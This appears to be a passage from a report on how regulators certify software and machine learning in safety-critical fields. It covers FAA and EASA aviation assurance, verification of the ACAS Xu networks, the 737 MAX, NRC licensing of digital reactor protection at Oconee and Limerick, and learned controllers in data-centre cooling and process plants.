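The code that multiplies inputs by parameters is ordinary software, so a developer could meet the Level A objectives for it. But, as under IEC 61508, full test coverage of that code reveals almost nothing about the parameters. Failures are also harder to analyse. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects, but the FAA notes that a network's abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify.

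### What formal verification proved

Formal verification can fill part of this gap because it proves a statement about every input in a range instead of sampling a few. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a method called Reluplex and tried it on the ACAS Xu networks. Each hidden unit in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Specifying which units output zero reduces the network to linear equations that a computer can solve. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

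Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that 42 of the networks never output "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input that violated another property, where a network changed its instruction when it should have kept the turn or cancelled it. On a third property, the program ran out of time without an answer.

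All these properties concern a single reply from a network, but avoiding a collision takes a series of replies, each of which changes the next situation. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters and found some that ended in collisions. A network can therefore satisfy its proven properties and still fail to prevent a collision. Their analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly and another aircraft that flew straight, so real conditions would be harder. The networks were research prototypes, and the standards for ACAS X use tables instead.

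Proofs also depend on people choosing the right properties to prove. This is fairly easy with five physically meaningful inputs, but with a camera image, even "there is a runway ahead" is hard to define mathematically.

### EASA's levels and learning assurance

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 systems process information unconnected to any decision. Level 1 systems assist a person who decides. At Level 2, which EASA also calls human-AI teaming, the system decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it. This level includes closed-loop control. At Level 3, the system acts with little or no human intervention.

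Because machine learning breaks the link between requirements and parameters, EASA relies instead on learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, training and testing. For a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway, the developer would first define the conditions it must handle, such as types of runway, weather and light. The developer would then show that the images represent those conditions and are correctly labelled, and keep some images out of training for a final test. After training, the developer would convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, since the conversion can change its answers.

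This evidence is useful but much weaker than the one-in-a-billion target requires. Even if the system made no mistakes on 100,000 independent test images, the developer could claim only that it fails on fewer than about three in 100,000. A critical function would also need other protection, such as a separate monitor.

None of this is binding yet. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval, but a manufacturer can use it in a certification project if EASA agrees to the terms for that project. Approval is therefore possible, but the lack of a rule makes it uncertain and expensive.

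EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and cover only systems that learn from data (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). A second proposal would apply these standards to each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but as of September 2026 EASA had not published it or answered the comments on the first (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

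The second proposal will take more work. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. The AI Act may not put much pressure on EASA, since it leaves civil aviation mostly to aviation law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act's duties for AI safety components in regulated products will now start in August 2028.

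EASA's guidance is already moving beyond its proposed rules. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, as well as symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover with learning assurance because there may be no fixed set of data to inspect. If the system trains in a simulator, its own actions determine what data it receives, so an assessor has to judge the simulator too.

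EASA and the FAA also intend to rely on an industry standard. A joint committee of the engineering society SAE and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, began work on one in 2019. The standard was still unfinished when EASA issued its March 2024 paper.

### The FAA's position

The FAA published its roadmap in the summer of 2024, four years after EASA's first. The FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for a frozen model, because they require only that a system does its job and that any failure has acceptable effects. The problem is the guidance on how to prove this, including on traceability. That barrier is easier to remove than it looks, because the FAA can accept a new kind of evidence for a single project, in a document called an issue paper, without changing any regulation.

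The FAA suggests allowing AI first in functions whose failure would have minor effects, then in more critical ones as experience grows. Experimental aircraft and small drones could provide some of that experience. On a small drone, Level D software may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. The FAA would require assurance for each new version of a frozen model, and it treats systems that keep learning in flight as a research topic.

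The FAA and EASA disagree about how to describe automation. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give pilots a false idea of what a system can do. The FAA instead asks whether a pilot must supervise an automated task and whether the pilot could do it unaided. If the task needs no supervision and the pilot has no means of performing it, it counts as autonomous, and the automation must handle every possible condition. This definition is clearer than EASA's Level 3, which covers both limited human intervention and none.

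AI could also change how certification itself is done. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in November 2026 that the agency was looking at AI for certification projects (Daleo 2026, *Bedford*). EASA would not require approval of an AI tool if people fully and independently check its output. This rule is sensible, but people use such tools to save time, which gives them a reason to check less.

### What regulators have approved

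Few machine learning systems have got far toward approval. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI still has to move beyond decision support. The examples below range from a finished standard to a demonstration.

| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Avoids collisions | Standards complete, using calculated tables |
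| Daedalean's visual landing guidance | Guides an aircraft to a runway by camera | Case study in EASA's 2024 paper |
| Boeing's auto-taxi system | Moves an aircraft on the ground | Case study in EASA's 2024 paper |
| Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI | Helps crews compare options | Finalist in an EASA competition, September 2026 |

The case studies tested EASA's guidance but did not amount to approval of the products. Only ACAS X has completed the full process, and it avoids the hardest problem because engineers can recalculate every entry in its tables.

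The FAA has conflicting roles because it both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Democratic lawmakers want Congress's audit office to review how the agency assessed the risks of its new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX used conventional software, but its history shows how approval can weaken under commercial pressure. The FAA lets some companies carry out certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of employees who represent the FAA does this work.

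In 2010 Airbus launched a more efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training.

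Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. It later gave MCAS much more power at low speed, and key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out Boeing's design, which relied on one sensor at a time, because regulations do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

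False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (ch-aviation, *US FAA allows Boeing to certify B737 MAX, B787 aircraft*, 2026). MCAS worked as specified, so testing the code more thoroughly against its requirements would not have revealed the mistake in those requirements.

The congressional investigators also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure while the formal process was in force. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the wrong rating.

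The same weakness would affect machine learning. If the FAA first allows it in minor functions, a manufacturer that cannot certify a network at Level A has a reason to argue that pilots would catch the network's mistakes. The FAA now acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures do not account for the range of pilot behaviour.

After the crashes, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members of units like Boeing's and made it illegal for companies to interfere with those members' work. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency had reviewed the assumptions about pilots.

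Commercial pressure returned within two years. The 2020 law required aircraft certified after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, but two further versions of the MAX were behind schedule. Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements in exchange.

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each newly built aircraft is safe to fly. After a door-sized panel blew out of a MAX in 2024, the agency capped production too, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. This was a cautious way to restore delegation, but it did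 not test Boeing's judgement about new software.

Congress is considering delegating more of the certification of air taxis. A bill that passed a Senate committee in July 2026 would require the FAA to issue guidance on this delegation and publish expected certification timelines, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026). The timelines would help manufacturers plan, but would also make it easier to blame an FAA engineer who wants another month to question a hazard rating.

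## Why nuclear plants took decades to adopt digital controls

Aviation regulators judge software safety mainly by evidence of careful development. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also asks for that evidence, but does not consider it enough for the systems that protect a reactor. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC concluded from experience that quality assurance alone does not reliably stop one fault from disabling several parts of a digital system at once. All 104 US reactors operating in 2011 had started out with analog controls, Nuclear News reported that year. The NRC's concern explains part of the US delay in adopting digital controls, and licensing costs and weak incentives explain much of the rest.

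### How one fault can disable every channel

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and inserts the control rods if any of them passes a limit. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the system has four channels with separate power supplies. The reactor shuts down when any two detect a problem, so a single faulty channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

Redundant channels work well against parts that wear out, because those parts rarely fail at the same moment. Software does not wear out, and the NRC tells its inspectors that any software fault is present at installation and identical in every channel that runs the same program. Suppose a programmer enters the wrong pressure limit for low-power operation. If the pressure then rises too high at low power, all four channels read their sensors correctly but compare the reading with the same wrong limit,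 so none triggers a shutdown. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, notes in *SECY-22-0076, Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) that processors can also lock up without any sign of trouble or run out of time to finish their calculations.

Suppose that in an emergency each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure, independent of the others, and that the shared program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that this emergency triggers. Hardware alone defeats the system only if at least three channels fail together:

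4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

| Design | Chance of failing in the emergency |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 500 |
| Four channels, perfect software | 1 in 250 million |
| Four channels, same software | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four channels, same software, plus a different backup that fails one time in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The three extra channels only halve the risk, and a fifth channel would make almost no difference. A fairly crude backup reduces the risk a hundredfold if it does not share the fault.

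### Demands for a different backup

Designers of protection systems have worried about common-cause failure since the mid-1960s, Dorman (2022) told the NRC's commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*. The NRC began receiving applications for digital protection equipment in the 1970s. Analog equipment caused less concern because it has no software and cannot combine as many functions in one system.

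In 1993 the commissioners set a policy for digital systems that required owners to consider a common-cause failure during every accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or a substitute for it. The control room also needed independent displays and controls so that operators could start critical functions by hand. The commissioners softened parts of the staff's proposal, for instance by not requiring the manual controls to meet the standards for safety equipment.

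Regulators outside the United States also required diverse backups, and sometimes asked for more than the NRC did. Britain required a hardwired backup at Sizewell B, and Finland required an automatic one at Olkiluoto 3. The NRC also compared its approach with those of other hazardous industries and told Congress in 2018 that most used similar methods, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

### Which changes need permission

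Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US owner can make some changes to a plant without NRC approval. In the early 1990s, the rule required approval for any change that might make an accident or malfunction more likely or more harmful, or create a new type of malfunction.

In 1992 the NRC proposed requiring approval for essentially every digital replacement of safety equipment, on the grounds that each might introduce new malfunctions. It relaxed this position after objections, as it explained in *Use of NUMARC/EPRI TR-102348, Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (1995). Owners could install a simple digital device without approval if a software failure could not cause a new type of malfunction. They had to apply for approval if they could not tell whether the new device was more or less safe than the old one. Replacing a whole reactor protection system would probably still need a review.

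The rule now allows a minimal increase in the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions. Under NRC (2018) guidance, a plant owner can argue in writing that a digital failure is sufficiently unlikely, based on the equipment's design, the quality of its development and experience with it. But the NRC did not intend this guidance for reactor protection systems.

The rule made some upgrades much easier than others at the same plant. Between 1998 and 2008, Oconee's owner, Duke Energy, installed digital controls for the turbines, the control rod drives and much else. POWER reported that upgrading the protection system required a change to the licence, while upgrading systems without a safety role did not.

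### Oconee

By the time Duke turned to Oconee's protection system, several US plants had replaced parts of theirs. Palo Verde and Waterford, for example, had digital core protection calculators, and Wolf Creek had a digital system for isolating steam and feedwater lines. In 2000 the NRC approved four digital platforms for general use in safety systems, but each plant still needed approval for its own application of one.

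Duke approved the Oconee project internally in 2003 and applied to the NRC in 2006. It withdrew that application because its supplier, Areva, was still designing the system and the NRC wanted the final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008 and received approval two years later, after 142 document submissions and four audits. It installed the new systems on the three reactors between 2011 and 2013, at a total cost of about $300 million, according to NS Energy.

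Nuclear Engineering International put most of the blame for the slow review on Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-standing guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge the alternatives. Areva wanted to check the software partly with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. To avoid further delay, the NRC accepted factory tests of the system instead. But the NRC was also issuing new guidance during the review. It had given the platform general approval in 2000, but that approval saved less time because the platform had since changed so much that Areva had to describe eight years of revisions.

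Licensing was evidently not the only obstacle, because approval did not always lead to installation. The NRC chose a new protection system at Diablo Canyon in California as the pilot for the licensing guidance it had developed with the industry between 2006 and 2011. A supplier told Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that the plant obtained approval but never installed the system. The supplier blamed circumstances at the plant, which was then likely to close.

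### Two attempts to make approval easier

Under the usual process, an owner could spend years on detailed design and testing before learning whether the NRC would allow the upgrade. In 2018 the NRC introduced an alternate review that lets it decide before that work is complete. The owner risks less money, but the NRC has to judge an unfinished system and check the rest later.

In May 2023 the commissioners also relaxed the policy on common-cause failure. An owner may now avoid adding a backup of a different design by showing that the failure would add little risk. Suppose an accident that needs a particular safety function happens once in 10,000 years, and the owner pessimistically assumes that a software fault would disable the function in one such accident in 100. The accident and the fault would coincide once in a million years, and the owner could argue that this is too rare to justify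 a backup.

Dorman explained that engineers do not have enough experience to estimate the probability of such faults with confidence, which makes the pessimistic assumption necessary. For the most important equipment, the NRC's staff therefore would not accept an argument that good design had made a fault unlikely.

In one vote, the commissioners relaxed thirty years of policy on backups further than their staff had proposed. The industry wanted more flexibility on the independent manual controls, but the staff thought this impractical because operators would need those controls if the software failed. The final policy, issued to the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Veil, 2023), allows an owner to propose a different approach if the owner can make a convincing case that the plant would be equally safe.

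### Limerick

The two reactors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania entered service in 1986 and 1990. Their licences last until 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, so the owner has time to recover the cost of new controls. Keeping the old ones was also becoming more expensive.

Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, thought the NRC and the industry had already removed most of the regulatory barriers. Owners still hesitated because nobody wanted to be the first to try the alternate review on a reactor protection system. The first applicant pays to find out what the NRC will ask, and later applicants can copy the answers, so each owner has a reason to wait. Hunton and colleagues come from a national laboratory and Constellation, Limerick's owner, and their project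 was meant to persuade other owners to upgrade, so they may have underestimated the remaining barriers.

Federal money helped end the delay. In October 2021 the government awarded $50 million, and Exelon, which then owned the plant, agreed to contribute $42 million, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Awards $50 Million in Cost-Share with Exelon Generation* (2021). By the time of approval, Constellation (2026) put the project's cost at $167 million. If the federal contribution is still $50 million, it covers about 30 percent of that cost, down from 54 percent of the $92 million announced in 2021.

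The new system takes over three main jobs from separate analog systems: shutting down the reactor, closing the pipes that lead out of the containment building and starting emergency cooling. With all three on one platform, a common-cause failure could have a larger effect. US rules therefore require an independent backup system that acts if the normal shutdown fails. Hunton and colleagues describe a plan to move this backup to a separate set of digital controls.

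Constellation applied to the NRC on 26 September 2022. A year later it had to replace the entire application because it had accidentally put confidential information in the public version. It sent 30 supplementary letters in all, including the replacement and one that predated the application. The NRC approved the application on 2 January 2026 (NRC, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2*, 2026).

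| | Oconee | Limerick |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 3 | 2 |
| Successful application | January 2008 | September 2022 |
| Approval | January 2010 | January 2026 |
| Time under review | 2 years | 3 years 3 months |
| Supplements | 16 | 30 |
| Reported cost per reactor | About $100 million | About $84 million |

The streamlined review took longer than Oconee's, but the comparison is a little unfair because Limerick's system covers more functions and Duke had already learned what the NRC wanted from its withdrawn application. Hardware caused difficulty as well as software. Some of Constellation's letters in 2025 answered questions about whether the equipment would withstand earthquakes, harsh conditions and electromagnetic interference. The NRC approved the project before the company had finished testing the hardware for these conditions, but required it to finish before restarting a reactor after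 installation. Limerick's cost figure predates installation, so the final cost may be higher.

NRC (2026) called Limerick the first operating plant it had authorized to replace multiple analog safety systems with a single digital plant protection system. The word "operating" matters because the new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were digital from the start. NRC (2010) had earlier described its Oconee approval as the first for an integrated digital system covering both reactor shutdown and engineered safeguards, such as emergency cooling. The Department of Energy's claim that Limerick would have the first fully digital safety system upgrade is therefore hard to reconcile with Oconee.

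### Why other countries moved earlier

France had digital protection in its 1,300-megawatt reactors from the mid-1980s. Britain followed with Sizewell B in 1995, Japan with Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in 1996 and South Korea with Ulchin 5 in 2004. All were new plants. A builder can include digital controls in a design that needs a full review anyway, whereas the owner of an existing plant has to have an approved licence reviewed again and fit the work into planned outages. The United States completed very few reactors between the mid-1990s and the 2020s, so it had little chance to adopt digital protection this way.

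Some European owners converted old reactors to digital protection, so new construction explains only part of the change. Nuclear Engineering International listed Switzerland and Sweden among the countries with fully digital protection by 2010, but neither had started up a new reactor since the mid-1980s, so much of that equipment must have been retrofitted.

Technical caution is a poor explanation for the difference between countries. Britain and Finland worried about common-cause failure at least as much as the NRC did, but they required hardwired backups rather than keeping the main system analog.

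Licensing costs explain more of the delay. France built 20 reactors of one 1,300-megawatt type for a single owner, which could spread the cost of developing and reviewing one protection system across all of them. South Korea also built standard designs in series. US plants differ much more, and an owner with two or three similar reactors can spread the cost across only those.

Financial incentives also mattered. A new protection system generates no extra electricity, and a mistake during installation can keep a reactor shut. If one of Limerick's reactors earned $50 per megawatt-hour, each extra day offline would cost about $1.4 million in revenue. Duke could hope to recover the cost of Oconee's upgrade through regulated rates, while Limerick sells its electricity on the market and received a federal subsidy. Two plants are too few to show that this difference was decisive, but it is consistent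 with how US utility regulation rewards capital spending.

Digital controls also caused delays abroad, including in countries that adopted digital protection early. Canada's regulator held up the start of the Darlington plant around 1990 while reviewers compared its shutdown software, line by line, with mathematical tables of what it should do. In late 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly questioned whether the control and protection systems in the type of reactor being built at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland were independent enough of each other. Disputes over the design of the digital controls were one of several reasons why that reactor, planned for 2009, did not enter regular service until 2023.

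### Where machine learning stands

No reactor appears to have a machine-learning model in its protection system, and Limerick's new system is conventional software. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written by advisers to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), examined how ONR's rules would apply to machine learning, mostly considering frozen models, which do not keep learning in use. It found the basic safety principles sound, but concluded that the detailed guidance needed new interpretation and that methods for validating the models were still immature. In 2024 the British, Canadian and US regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear work, but these are advice and do not give an owner a defined route to approval.

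Common-cause failure would be a serious problem for a trained model. Four copies of a frozen network have the same parameters and make the same mistakes. A second network with different parameters but the same training records would be a doubtful backup, because both could fail on the same rare event. The NRC's staff already refuse to accept that careful design makes faults unlikely in the most important conventional software, and the evidence for a network would be weaker.

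An owner could try to satisfy the revised policy by assuming that the network fails whenever the plant needs it and showing that a conventional backup would be enough. But in that case the network would add little to the safety case, and the owner would have little reason to pay for licensing it.

Machine learning is easier to introduce in equipment that has no safety role. A model that tunes turbine controls might not need prior approval under 10 CFR 50.59 if the owner could show that it would not more than minimally increase the likelihood of accidents or create new kinds of malfunction. That is harder to show for a neural network whose possible failures engineers cannot list. A model that only advises operators faces even fewer obstacles. Oconee's protection system has a hardwired one-way connection to the plant's information computer, and this kind of link would let a model read protection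 data without being able to send commands back.

### Whether Limerick will speed up later upgrades

The NRC says the approval will make it easier for other plants to upgrade to digital controls. Boiling water reactors, the type at Limerick, make up about a third of the US fleet, and Constellation owns several more of them. The company could reuse much of the design, and NRC reviewers would already know the system. The agency is also under pressure from executive orders and a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, to work faster.

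Nuclear Engineering International also called Oconee's approval a significant milestone in improving the licensing of digital safety systems, but 16 years later the NRC still described much of the operating fleet as dependent on analog controls. Limerick's benefit to other plants could fade in the same way if their owners wait so long that the product, the guidance and the reviewers change.

A shorter review would remove only part of the wait. Constellation refuels each Limerick reactor about every two years and plans to install the equipment during those outages. If the next plant's review took two years instead of three and a quarter, its owner would still have to design the changes, train operators and wait for an outage at each reactor. An application from an owner without a federal grant would be better evidence than another statement that Limerick had made upgrades easier.

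## Supervisory optimization outside the scope of safety certification

Duke needed a licence change for Oconee's protection system but not for its turbine controls. Similarly, at a process plant, an assessor certifies the emergency shutdown equipment, and the owner decides how to run the plant during normal operation. Those decisions usually include the setpoints, so engineers have been able to use optimizers, and more recently trained models, to control working plants without having the software certified.

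### Where certification stops

The ordinary control system in a refinery or chemical plant does not have to meet IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the US committee for the standard, says on its podcast that this is because the system runs the plant and does not shut it down. Since the system is exempt, engineers assessing safety may assume that it makes an accident at most ten times less frequent, as in the tank calculation.

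Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A certified shutdown cuts off the fuel, but restarting the furnace takes a long time and can spoil the product. Some owners therefore delay the shutdown so that the ordinary control system can first turn the flame down to a minimum. They may count this step as the factor of ten, unless a fault in the same control system caused the low flow.

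A trained model could set this furnace's flow and firing rate without being certified. But if the model's mistakes could cause low flow, the engineers should no longer count on the control system to respond to it. The certified shutdown would then have to provide the tenfold risk reduction previously credited to the control system.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major chemical hazards, classifies a control system as safety-related if the owner claims that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An owner who wants to leave the system uncertified has to assume that it will fail dangerously at least that often and provide enough protection to deal with those failures. HSE also expects the owner to design the system so that its failures do not make more demands on the protection than the designers anticipated.

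This arrangement depends on keeping control and protection separate. HSE tells its inspectors to look for independence between the two, but equipment makers are bringing them closer together. The 61508 Association (2023) reports that integrated systems are increasingly common, although few designs yet run both functions in the same logic unit. Such units can be certified, but if a model can write to one, only barriers inside the product separate the model from the shutdown function.

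### Limits around a learned controller

Engineers can also put conventional software around a trained model. In the best-known design, called Simplex, a monitor hands control to a simpler backup before the process becomes unsafe, as in the architecture that Myklebust and colleagues adapted. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified main controller can be a neural network, complex conventional software or a human pilot.

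Suppose a network controls the pressure in the tank, and the certified shutdown acts at 20 bar. The pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar a second, the monitor checks it every second, and the backup takes 10 seconds to stop a rise. The pressure could rise 0.1 bar before the next check and another 1 bar before the backup stops it, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 18.9 bar or lower. If the monitor checked only every five minutes, the pressure could rise by 30 bar between checks, and no switching point would be low enough.

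The design suits machine learning because this calculation requires no knowledge of how the network works. But it relies on the figures of 0.1 bar and 10 seconds. If a blocked outlet makes the pressure rise faster than assumed, the monitor switches too late and the certified shutdown has to act.

The setpoint clamp at the Brisbane booster station is a cruder version of a Simplex monitor. It limits the setpoints the model can send, while a Simplex monitor also checks the state of the process. The monitor needs certification only if the owner relies on it to reduce risk by more than the permitted factor of ten.

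Verifying the backup can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks at runtime. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. As in a reactor, a second trained network would be a poor safeguard, because correlated faults are common in learned components, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

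### Model predictive control

Owners accepted an optimizer above their existing controllers long before neural networks were good enough for the job. Engineers at Shell and in France developed model predictive control for refineries and chemical plants in the 1970s. The program uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how each possible series of setpoint changes would affect temperatures, pressures and flows over the next minutes or hours. It then picks the series that minimizes a cost such as:

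cost = Σ (predicted value − target)² + w × Σ (setpoint change)²

The weight w discourages abrupt changes, and the program rejects any series of changes that it predicts will break a limit. It makes only the first change in the series, measures the result and calculates again. The local controllers still move the valves, and the shutdown system is unchanged.

The engineers Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell asked vendors how many of these systems they had installed. The total was about 2,200 in the mid-1990s and more than 4,500 by 1999, mostly in refineries. Some twenty years after the first installations, the total was growing by about 20 percent a year.

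Software that needs no new field equipment might be expected to spread faster than digital relays. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any time is a constant, k, multiplied by the share of potential users who have not yet adopted. If only a few suitable plants had the software in the late 1990s, k was a little under 0.2, about the same as for digital relays. If half of the suitable plants already had it, k was nearly 0.4. The surveys counted installations but not suitable plants, so they cannot show which estimate is right.

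The main cost of model predictive control was probably engineering time. Engineers had to disturb each plant on purpose, record how it responded, fit a model to the data and refit it when the plant changed. A large refinery could recover that cost from a small gain in output, but a small waterworks could not.

Decades ago, plant owners were already letting software fitted to plant data choose setpoints. But most of the models were simple enough for an engineer to check. If a model predicted that opening a steam valve would cool a column, an engineer could see that it was wrong. A neural network with thousands of parameters can't be checked this way, but it may avoid much of the engineering cost that kept optimizers out of smaller plants.

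### Learned controllers in service

Google's data centres are the best-known case. From 2016, a model recommended cooling settings to the operators, who decided whether to use them. Energy use for cooling fell by around 40 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) announced that the system now controlled cooling directly at several sites, with operators supervising.

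Every five minutes, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software then sends the best permitted combination to the data centre, where the local control system checks it before acting, according to Cooling Post. ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms. The move from advice to closed-loop control took two years. Google owned the buildings, paid for the electricity and employed the operators, so it could change how it chose cooling settings without anyone else's approval.

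MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports that the autonomous system's energy savings grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent over nine months. The improvement may be due to more training data or, unless Google corrected for the weather, to the change of seasons. DeepMind said it had kept the system within a narrower operating range for safety, so it saved less energy than it could have.

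A later trial gives a much fuller account of a similar system. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the chillers at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their software read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It worked as follows:

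1. It generated 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within bounds.
3. The software discarded every combination that it predicted would break a bound.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried one whose effect was uncertain in order to learn from it.
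5. The building's own control system checked the choice and could change it.

In the third step, the software added a margin for uncertainty, which it measured by how much the networks disagreed. Suppose the water must stay below 7.5 °C and the margin is twice the standard deviation of the predictions. If the predictions for one combination average 7.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the total is 7.4 °C and the combination passes. If the predictions for another average 6.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, the total is 8.0 °C and the software rejects it, although its average prediction is cooler.

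The software could guarantee the limits on its own settings. It could keep the measured quantities within bounds only if the networks predicted correctly, and Luo and colleagues sometimes had to make manual adjustments. When no option was safe, the software handed control back to the building's ordinary rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Brief violations were tolerable in a building's cooling system but would be much less acceptable in a tank that can explode, where something that does not share the model's mistakes has to enforce the bound.

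The trial alternated between the learned controller and the ordinary rules from day to day, so both faced similar weather. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. The trial is better evidence than Google's figures because it has a proper comparison, but it covers only two sites, and the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane.

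The software retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far. No assessor had to approve each version, so Luo and colleagues could switch control to a new model every morning.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doubts whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source confirms it. Luo and colleagues describe their main algorithm as similar to Google's, which makes it more likely that Google's system does count. The label matters little for safety, since neural networks' predictions determine the settings in either case.

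In the strongest case from a process plant, a reinforcement learning system went beyond choosing setpoints and moved the valves itself. The control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let it run part of a distillation column in Japan for 35 days in early 2022. Experienced operators had previously adjusted those valves by hand because ordinary controllers could not cope with the disturbances. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. It reportedly cut steam consumption by 40 percent compared with manual control. That figure comes from the vendor and its customer, and manual control is easier to beat than a good optimizer.

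Machine learning could therefore control actuators directly without new certification rules. The column already had valves that a computer could move and a separate shutdown system, so the owner could treat the model as part of ordinary control.

Most research is still far from use in a working plant. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), for example, tests a model on a simulated reactor. The model adjusts the recipe for a batch of plastic and the tuning of the conventional controllers that carry it out. Because it makes only a few such choices per batch, it is easier to train and inspect than a model that moves valves continuously.

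### What grid operators use

Power grids already have automatic optimizers. In Texas, a program calculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce, without a person approving each target. The program is conventional software, and grid operators mostly use machine learning to predict its inputs or to help people interpret what the grid is doing.

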